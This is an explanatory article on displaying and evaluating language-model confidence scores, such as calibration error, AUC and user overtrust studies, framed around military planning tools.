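# Displaying language-model confidence scores when calibration is imperfect

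## What a confidence score claims and how to judge it

A confidence score is a number or phrase that a tool shows beside a language model's answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a score can help readers who cannot check every answer. But the score is itself an estimate, and often a poor one, so anyone who builds, approves or relies on such a display needs a way to tell a good score from a bad one.

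Take a staff officer who asks a planning tool for the length of the runway at a particular airfield. The tool returns a figure and, next to it, "90% confident". The usual technical reading of that number concerns a group of answers: of all the answers that the tool marks 90%, about nine in ten should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

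$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A score that meets this condition is calibrated. If a model gives 100 answers at 80%, about 80 of them should be right.

The 90% therefore does not measure the runway answer itself, which is either right or wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that data can reveal averages over large enough groups of cases but not the probability of a single case. A single case also belongs to many groups, each of which may give it a different probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses this difficulty under its traditional name, the reference class problem. Suppose the tool has marked 50 answers about airfields at 90% and 45 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. Of the 50, 25 concern domestic airfields and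 are all right, while 25 concern foreign airfields and 20 of those are right. An officer who asks about a foreign airfield then sees a 90% label on an answer from a group that is right 80% of the time.

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a discussion of whether risk scores treat people fairly, Hu (2024) argues that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because anyone can gather an imperfect predictor's mistakes into a separate group. A claim that a military tool's score is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which questions the score is calibrated on.

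### What "confidence" refers to

An intelligence analyst may read "confident" in a different sense. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for analytic products, uses "confidence" to describe how strong the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of its sources. It uses separate terms for likelihood, such as "very likely" for 80 to 95%, and prohibits combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. To a reader trained on these rules, "90% confident" mislabels a likelihood as confidence.

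Even among people, the rules have not settled how likelihood differs from confidence. A National Intelligence University paper, completed in 2019 and released in 2024, describes analysts who disagree about the distinction and senior readers who are confused by sentences that contain both. It also describes a 1976 trial in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages for the chance that a judgment was valid and letters for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the scheme.

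Research on language models uses "confidence" in the likelihood sense, and even there one answer can have four different values attached to it:

- **Model confidence** is a probability that the answer is right, computed from the model's internal outputs. A model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and these can serve as a score.
- **Stated confidence**, or verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
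- **Displayed confidence** is what the interface shows the user, after any correction or translation into words.
- **Human confidence** is the user's own estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right.

For the runway answer, these might be 0.70, 95%, 90% and 97%, the last after the officer has read a well-written explanation. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a test result for one kind of confidence does not carry over to another.

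In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the model's probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's text, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In one illustration, model confidence is 0.46 and human confidence is 0.95 for a wrong answer.

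Two terms from that work recur in the field. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between human confidence and model confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well human confidence and model confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps were substantial for the participants, who were civilians recruited online and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

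### One hundred answers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether scores are high or low overall. A small invented test shows how to calculate both.

A tester asks the tool 100 factual questions and marks every answer. The tool displays 90% confidence for 50 of the answers, and 35 of those are right. It displays 60% for the other 50, and 30 of those are right. Accuracy is 65%, while the average displayed confidence is 75%, so the tool is overconfident by ten points overall.

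A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels the scores are too high. The horizontal axis gives the confidence, the vertical axis gives the share of answers that are right, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The answers shown at 60% are right 60% of the time, so their point lies on the diagonal. Those shown at 90% are right only 70% of the time, so their point lies well below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. A point based on three answers therefore looks the same as one based on three thousand.

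Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The tester sorts the answers into confidence bands, such as 80 to 90%, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the distances, weighting each by the number of answers in its band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of a band's answers that are right, and conf is the band's average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the band with the largest gap between accuracy and confidence. In the example, that gap is 0.20, in the band of answers an officer is most likely to accept without checking.

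ECE depends on how the tester draws the bands. Suppose 40 of the answers at 60% had been right instead of 30. Accuracy and average confidence would both be 75%, so a single wide band would give an ECE of zero. Two bands would give 0.20, because half the scores are 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a value of 0.20 could come from scores that are too high, too low or, as here, both.

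For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score; AUC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half a win, the formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}} N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \Bigl( I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(c_i = c_j) \Bigr)$$

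where $c_i$ is the score of right answer $i$, $c_j$ the score of wrong answer $j$, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The 65 right and 35 wrong answers make 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 35 × 20 = 700 of them. The two scores are equal in 35 × 15 + 30 × 20 = 1,125 pairs, which count as half each and add 562.5. The AUC is therefore 1,262.5 / 2,275, or about 0.555, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

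The treatment of ties can change the AUC substantially. Steyvers and colleagues print a formula that counts only outright wins, and on these 100 answers it would give 0.31, as if the score ranked answers worse than chance. A display that uses a handful of round numbers or phrases produces ties very often, so a tester who compares AUC figures should find out how ties were counted in each.

### Calibrated and useless, miscalibrated and useful

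Now suppose the tool shows 65% beside every answer. Since 65 of the 100 are right, calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. But the scores don't help an officer decide which answers to check, because they are all the same, which makes the AUC 0.5.

The opposite case is a tool that shows 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one. The score is dangerous if taken at face value, because an officer would accept answers marked 85%, which are always wrong. But someone who knew the pattern could catch every mistake by rejecting answers marked below 90%.

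| Score shown on the same 100 answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers, 60% on 50 | 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.2450 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 0.33 | 1 | 0.2545 |

The last column shows another common measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The Brier score is attractive as a single summary because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. In this example, though, it ranks the constant score first, even though that score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and ranks the score that separates them perfectly last. A buyer who sees only one of these columns can easily choose the wrong confidence score.

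Nearly constant scores do occur in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated and internal confidence of a small model that answered questions about clear images with 99% accuracy. On a reliability diagram, both scores were near the top of the scale, close to the diagonal, and looked the same. But the AUC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. When a model is nearly always right, a score that is high for every answer can have a low ECE without showing which few answers are wrong.

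Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a milder version of the opposite case on 99 trivia questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash, in a second query, for the probability that its answer was true. The stated probabilities averaged 78%, while 91% of the answers were right. This gave an ECE of 0.13, but the AUC was 0.92. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same method had a worse ECE than confidence given along with the answer (0.075 against 0.048) but a slightly better AUC (0.959 against 0.937). Each model made fewer than ten errors, so small differences like those for Claude Sonnet 5 may be due to chance.

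Calibration and discrimination can also conflict. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating confidence before and after a model reasons, reports a trade-off on a set of factual questions where accuracy was low. With the larger of two models, a rival method had a lower ECE, but CALIBER had a substantially higher AUC. If one must be chosen, there is a case for preferring discrimination. Recalibration (adjusting scores to match observed accuracy) can often correct scores that are too high or too low, but if it keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

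A military buyer probably won't find calibration figures in a vendor's documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Questions with an answer to check against

Every measure so far depends on marking each answer right or wrong, which takes care even for trivia. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, because automatic marking had rejected correct variants of names and at least one reference answer was wrong. When a correct answer with a high confidence score is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident.

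When a question has several right answers, a score based on how far a model's repeated answers agree can be low even if most of them are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. The model names a suitable drug in 18 of 20 answers, but the score falls to 0.3 because those 18 are divided between acetaminophen and ibuprofen. In the paper's tests of one large model, accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, while the agreement score fell from 51% to 36%. A planner who asks for "a suitable landing site" could see the same effect. Each answer can still be marked right or wrong, but the score partly measures how many good options exist.

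Much of planning is even less like the runway question. The U.S. Army's *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008) sorts problems by structure. Tank gunnery is well structured and has one correct solution. A battalion's defence of a piece of ground has no single correct solution, but professionals agree on what the problem is. Many modern campaigns are ill-structured problems, where professionals disagree about what the problem is. Solutions to ill-structured problems are "better-or-worse, not right-or-wrong", and there is no immediate or final test of them.

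A score of 90% beside a recommended course of action could mean several things. It could be the chance that the plan succeeds if the commander adopts it, a forecast that staff can never check for plans the commander rejects. It could be the chance that experienced planners would endorse the recommendation, which measures agreement. Or it could be the chance that the facts cited in support are accurate, which doesn't measure whether the recommendation itself is sound. The score can be tested only if the designer picks one of these meanings and collects outcomes for it, because otherwise nobody can calculate an ECE or an AUC.

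Expert marking helps only up to a point, because experts can disagree. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines its problem before proposing solutions. No single correct brief exists, so experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements across ten invented scenarios. The models met 58% of the requirements whose answer appeared in one document and 33% of those that required inference. When four credentialed planners independently marked the same 190 items, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and they split two against two on 26 items. A confidence score fitted to such marks would reflect the planners' disagreement.

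About 60% of the models' failures to meet a requirement were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. Scoring each sentence of a brief would miss nearly all of these failures, since an omitted point has no sentence to score. A planning tool can sensibly put a percentage beside the runway length in a brief, but a percentage for the whole brief or its recommended course of action would need a definition of "right" that the staff could apply and mostly agree on.

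## How much confidence people read into an answer with no score

People judge how far to trust a model's answer even when the tool gives them no score. For example, an officer who reads a runway length followed by a tidy paragraph about the airfield will form some level of confidence based on the text, the topic and past experience with the tool. A confidence score is worth adding only if readers judge answers better with it than without it.

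Steyvers and colleagues measured this baseline directly with 301 native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words.

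In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, the text each model wrote when asked only to explain its answer. In the second, 179 people read explanations whose wording and length the researchers had altered.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
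| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The discrimination gap is large for all three models. When one answer is right and another is wrong, the model's confidence is higher for the right one about three times in four. People who had read the default explanations identified the right one about three times in five.

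The calibration gap is less consistent across models. It is about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini and its readers had similar ECE values but made different errors. The model was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions, while its readers erred more toward overconfidence. On a variant of ECE that counts only overconfident bands, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

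### What a longer explanation does

The second experiment used nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. The researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer. They set no length limit for long explanations and asked for as few words as possible in short ones. The third kind had no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

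The long explanations had a median length of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM2, and 95 for GPT-4o-mini. The short explanations had medians of 34, 24, and 24 words, respectively, and the bare statements had a median of nine. Each participant saw a question only once, in one of the nine styles.

People responded strongly to the wording. Whichever model had written the answers, people gave "sure" answers the highest probabilities, followed by "somewhat sure" and then "not sure" ones. Long explanations also produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. But the extra text did not help people find the errors. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two by a factor of about four.

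Both values are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations. A likely reason is that the researchers attached "sure" and "not sure" to answers regardless of whether the answers were right, so relying on the wording couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A longer explanation raises readers' confidence even when the answer, its accuracy and the model's confidence stay the same. This worsens readers' calibration if they already overestimate the model, as they did on the multiple-choice questions. If they underestimated it, the same increase would improve their calibration, so greater length doesn't always widen the calibration gap. Length had no clear effect on the discrimination gap.

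The altered explanations differed in content as well as tone. To explain why it was "not sure", a model had to argue against its own answer, and sometimes it endorsed a different one. In one published example about colliding carts, the short "not sure" text for answer A ends with the statement that the correct answer is D. Some of the drop in readers' confidence may come from this kind of contradiction.

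Other experiments find a weaker link between length and trust, or none. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested how an assistant's warmth and use of personal context affect trust, and found that answer length did not predict how much participants' confidence changed. But length varied only as a by-product of the changes to warmth and context, and adding context lengthened answers by only 21 words, much less than the difference between GPT-3.5's short and long explanations.

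In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Two long formats had very different effects: a list of five ranked diagnoses, which averaged 209 words, and a step-by-step explanation, which averaged 189. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw the ranked list followed its first entry 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw a brief output of about 63 words followed the wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time.

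The step-by-step group also made the most accurate diagnoses, scoring 12 percentage points above radiologists without help. Part of that advantage came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80% in the step-by-step format and 65% for the first entry of its list. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases on which the model did equally well in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Cutting every explanation to one line may lower readers' confidence, but these results give little reason to expect readers to catch more mistakes.

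### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Since people adjust to words such as "not sure", a tool could choose the words from the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule. If $p$ is the model's confidence and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two thresholds, then

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{not sure} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

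The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. An answer with a confidence of 0.70 would therefore be described as "somewhat sure" from GPT-3.5 but "sure" from GPT-4o-mini.

The rule narrowed both gaps for all three models, as the last column of the table shows. Readers' AUC rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69, still below the models' own. For GPT-4o-mini, readers' ECE fell below the model's.

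However, no participant used an assistant that followed the rule. The researchers simulated it by filtering the responses from the second experiment. They discarded an estimate if the participant had seen "I am sure" on an answer for which the rule would have chosen "not sure", then calculated ECE and AUC from the rest. The participants had seen certainty words that were unrelated to accuracy. In daily use, people might learn that "not sure" is a useful warning and heed it more, or they might get used to it and stop noticing it.

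The researchers also picked the thresholds that worked best on the same responses they used to measure the benefit, which favours the rule. When they tried other thresholds to check how much this mattered, readers' AUC averaged 0.649 and their ECE 0.203 across all settings for GPT-3.5. Both were better than with the default explanations, but the improvement was only a little over half of what the tuned thresholds gave. In a further experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the same kind of filtering produced similar gains.

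Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. Those who worked with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. For PaLM2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to model confidence left participants' accuracy unchanged because they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one. A staff officer who can look up the airfield in a directory is better able to correct a doubtful answer.

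Leaving out certainty words also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers introduced with strong expressions of certainty. In their own test, people saw hard geography questions with the opening words of an answer, and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. People may therefore trust a runway length stated plainly as much as one stated with strong certainty, or more.

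### Hard questions and older models

The size of the calibration gap depends heavily on which questions people see. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that model confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. This gave them many doubtful answers to study, but it also made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions and PaLM2 on 50%. GPT-4o-mini was right on 63% of them, compared with 85% of the full sample of 5,000 trivia questions.

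A reader who gives every trivia answer an 80% chance of being right would be 17 points overconfident on the selected questions and 5 points underconfident on the full sample. The finding that people overestimate language models therefore depends partly on the questions being hard. It would apply more to a planning tool whose users mostly bring it difficult problems than to one they use for routine lookups.

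The discrimination gap is more robust to question selection. The imaginary reader rates every answer the same, and so has an AUC of 0.5 on either set. GPT-4o-mini's own confidence had an AUC of 0.85 on the full sample and 0.78 on the selected questions. If real readers did no better on the full sample than on the selected questions, the gap in ordinary use would be wider than the published one.

The models in the study are now several generations old, and some newer ones are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence, reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both answered about 76% of its questions correctly. Not all newer models are well calibrated, however, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had an ECE of 0.344. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged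 88% and accuracy averaged 79% across the models it tested, and that overconfidence was greater on harder questions.

Discrimination shows less sign of progress. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published AUC values for model confidence and put the average at about 0.71, slightly below the values for the three models in Steyvers and colleagues' study. In the paper's simulation of a model with such an AUC, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also mean withholding 52% of the correct ones.

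Those figures describe only the model's side of each gap. Measuring the reader's side requires experiments with people, and the later experiments use different tasks and measures from those Steyvers and colleagues used.

### Explanations and false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. They judged whether DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had answered each problem correctly, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The model was right on four of the eight.

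Five groups of 25 people each saw something different beside the problem: the answer alone, the answer with the full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The paper defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judged right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | False trust |
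|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to participants who knew too little to judge an answer on its own. They still conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase false trust compared with no explanation, a conclusion their own figures don't support.

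The figures suggest that showing people an argument for an answer made them more likely to accept it. Acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and about 4 points for wrong ones. Each rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but the samples are too small to be sure that this format has an advantage over the others.

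These readers did resemble Steyvers and colleagues' participants in one respect. They were about as poor at spotting errors, although they judged a newer model's answers on different material. Their share of correct judgments, which is effectively an AUC when half the answers are right and people can only accept or reject, ran from 0.54 to 0.60 across the five groups. Knowledge of the subject made more difference than the format did. Among people who saw only the answer, 80% of judgments were correct on problems they said they could solve at once, compared with 47% on problems they said they could not solve.

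Users' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. If a vendor's survey shows that users like a tool's explanations, those users may still be missing more of its errors.

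People's confidence can also rise with almost no gain in their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

In intelligence work, before anyone judges an answer, someone has to decide whether to report one at all or to record that the matter is unknown. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online.

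Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment and gave a pre-recorded wrong answer to everyone who asked for advice, the rates were 44% and 3%.

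The next experiment also asked people how confident they were in their own answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. This differs slightly from confidence in the model's answer, although the two coincide when someone adopts the advice. With nothing at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of questions people got right was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Since the AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, some people must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI.

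Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with access to AI still declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to an average loss of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI declined 21%, got 33% right and lost 1.3 cents per question.

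Reminding people of the stakes before every question helped a little. In the third experiment, the reminders led people with AI to decline 8% of questions instead of 2%, and they asked for advice less often. People without AI who got the same reminders declined 41%.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as a planning tool might fill in a field unprompted. With nothing at stake, people who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw none. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%.

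These experiments are a severe case. The advice was almost always wrong, the questions were all about films, and the largest possible loss was 60 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether advice that is usually right would reduce declining as much. More confidence is less of a problem when the advice improves people's answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were more confident than those without, but also better calibrated, because they scored higher. Both groups remained badly overconfident. When they claimed to be 100% sure, those with access scored about 45% on average and those without about 35%.

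The effect still matters for anyone designing a display. A score helps users decide how much to believe an answer, but by then the tool has already filled a blank field with a specific figure. If users would have left the field blank without the tool, the score has to be low enough and noticeable enough to make them delete the figure.

### Readers with expertise

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were civilians recruited online, working outside any field they knew well. Military planners and analysts know more about their subject, but most of the evidence on expert readers comes from medicine. That evidence is about decisions rather than estimated probabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the lay readers' AUC of about 0.6.

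In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 on GPT-3.5's answers, against 0.579 for the others, and there was no good evidence of a real difference. Doctors working in their own speciality do better, since they can replace a wrong answer as well as doubt it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

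The citations both helped and misled physicians. The model's answer was right 93% of the time when most raters thought at least one source supported it, and 66% of the time when they did not. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source supporting the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they believed one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the difference may partly reflect which questions had tempting wrong answers.

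Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course were given six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT output contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose output had none.

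Long experience offers more protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The product was simulated, without a language model, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

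## Choosing which confidence score to take from the model

A tool that shows a confidence score beside an answer, such as a runway length, can get the score in five ways. It can (1) read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, (2) ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability of "true", (3) ask the model to state its confidence as a number or phrase, (4) repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or (5) run a classifier on the model's activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes text. These methods often give different scores for the same answer. They also require different kinds of access to the model, and several of the newest commercial models allow only the third and fourth.

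### Token probabilities

The simplest case is a choice from a fixed list. Suppose the tool asks which of four airfields, labelled A to D, can take a particular aircraft. The model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02 as its next token. These add up to 0.80, and the other 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not answers at all, such as "The" or a line break. Normalising means dividing by the total for the four letters:

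$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.02} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The result measures how much probability the model gives A relative to the other listed options. It requires no extra computing, but the interface must return the probability of every option letter, including those the model did not choose. The calculation assumes that one of the options is right. If none of the four airfields can take the aircraft, the normalised values still add up to one, and A may still get 0.75.

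Raw token probabilities are often much too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on four-option factual questions. To match its confidence to its accuracy, they had to divide the model's raw scores by 4.1 before turning them into probabilities. With that correction, a raw probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.57 if the other three options share the remainder equally. The scores still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.90.

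None of this works for free text, because there is no fixed list of alternatives to normalise over. The model might write "The runway is 2,400 metres long" or "Runway length: 2,400 m", and the probability of the fact is split between these and many other wordings. Multiplying the token probabilities gives longer sentences lower scores, whether or not they are true. A sentence of 20 tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.36, and one of 40 tokens scores 0.13. Averaging the token probabilities hides errors. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.98 and the one that gives the runway length has 0.30, the average is still almost 0.98.

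A page also contains many claims, some of which may be wrong. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. An officer can't tell from either percentage which claim to check.

A tool can instead split the page into claims and score each one. Meyer and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek Flash, which wrote five short claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence score. They could settle 88 of the 100 claims from Wikipedia articles, and 83 of those were right. Average confidence was 92% for the right claims and 83% for the five wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.88. One of the wrong claims scored at least 90%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the test shows that a false claim can get a high score even when each claim is scored separately.

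### Asking whether the answer is true

The second method scores a free-text answer by giving the model a choice between two options, so the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. The tool sends the question and answer back to the model with a prompt to label the answer true or false. If "true" gets a probability of 0.63 and "false" gets 0.27, the score is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70.

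Another score is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. It measures how plausible the model finds the answer on a second reading, and it requires token probabilities and one short extra query. Steyvers and colleagues used this score for GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers, where it separated right from wrong fairly well. Its weakness is that the same model both answers and checks. If the training data contained a wrong runway length, the model may give that figure and then rate it as true. The method also suits a single claim better than a full page, because a page with one error can't be rated simply as true or false.

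Researchers call this score P(True), but Meyer and colleagues also use that name for a stated confidence, which is a number the model writes in reply to a second query, with no token probabilities involved. A buyer who sees "P(True)" in a vendor's documents should ask which of the two the vendor means.

### A stated number or phrase

You can prompt a model for a confidence score through any interface that returns text, using a few extra tokens. These scores can be very good on easy questions. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, scores given along with the answers had AUC values above 0.93 for both models.

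Results on harder questions are much less favourable, and they raise doubts about what reported confidence measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models in two phases. In the first, each model answered a question and then rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit the answer to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know". The first phase did not mention this choice.

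Kumaran then calculated two AUC values for each score, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and one for committed answers from withheld ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the AUC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

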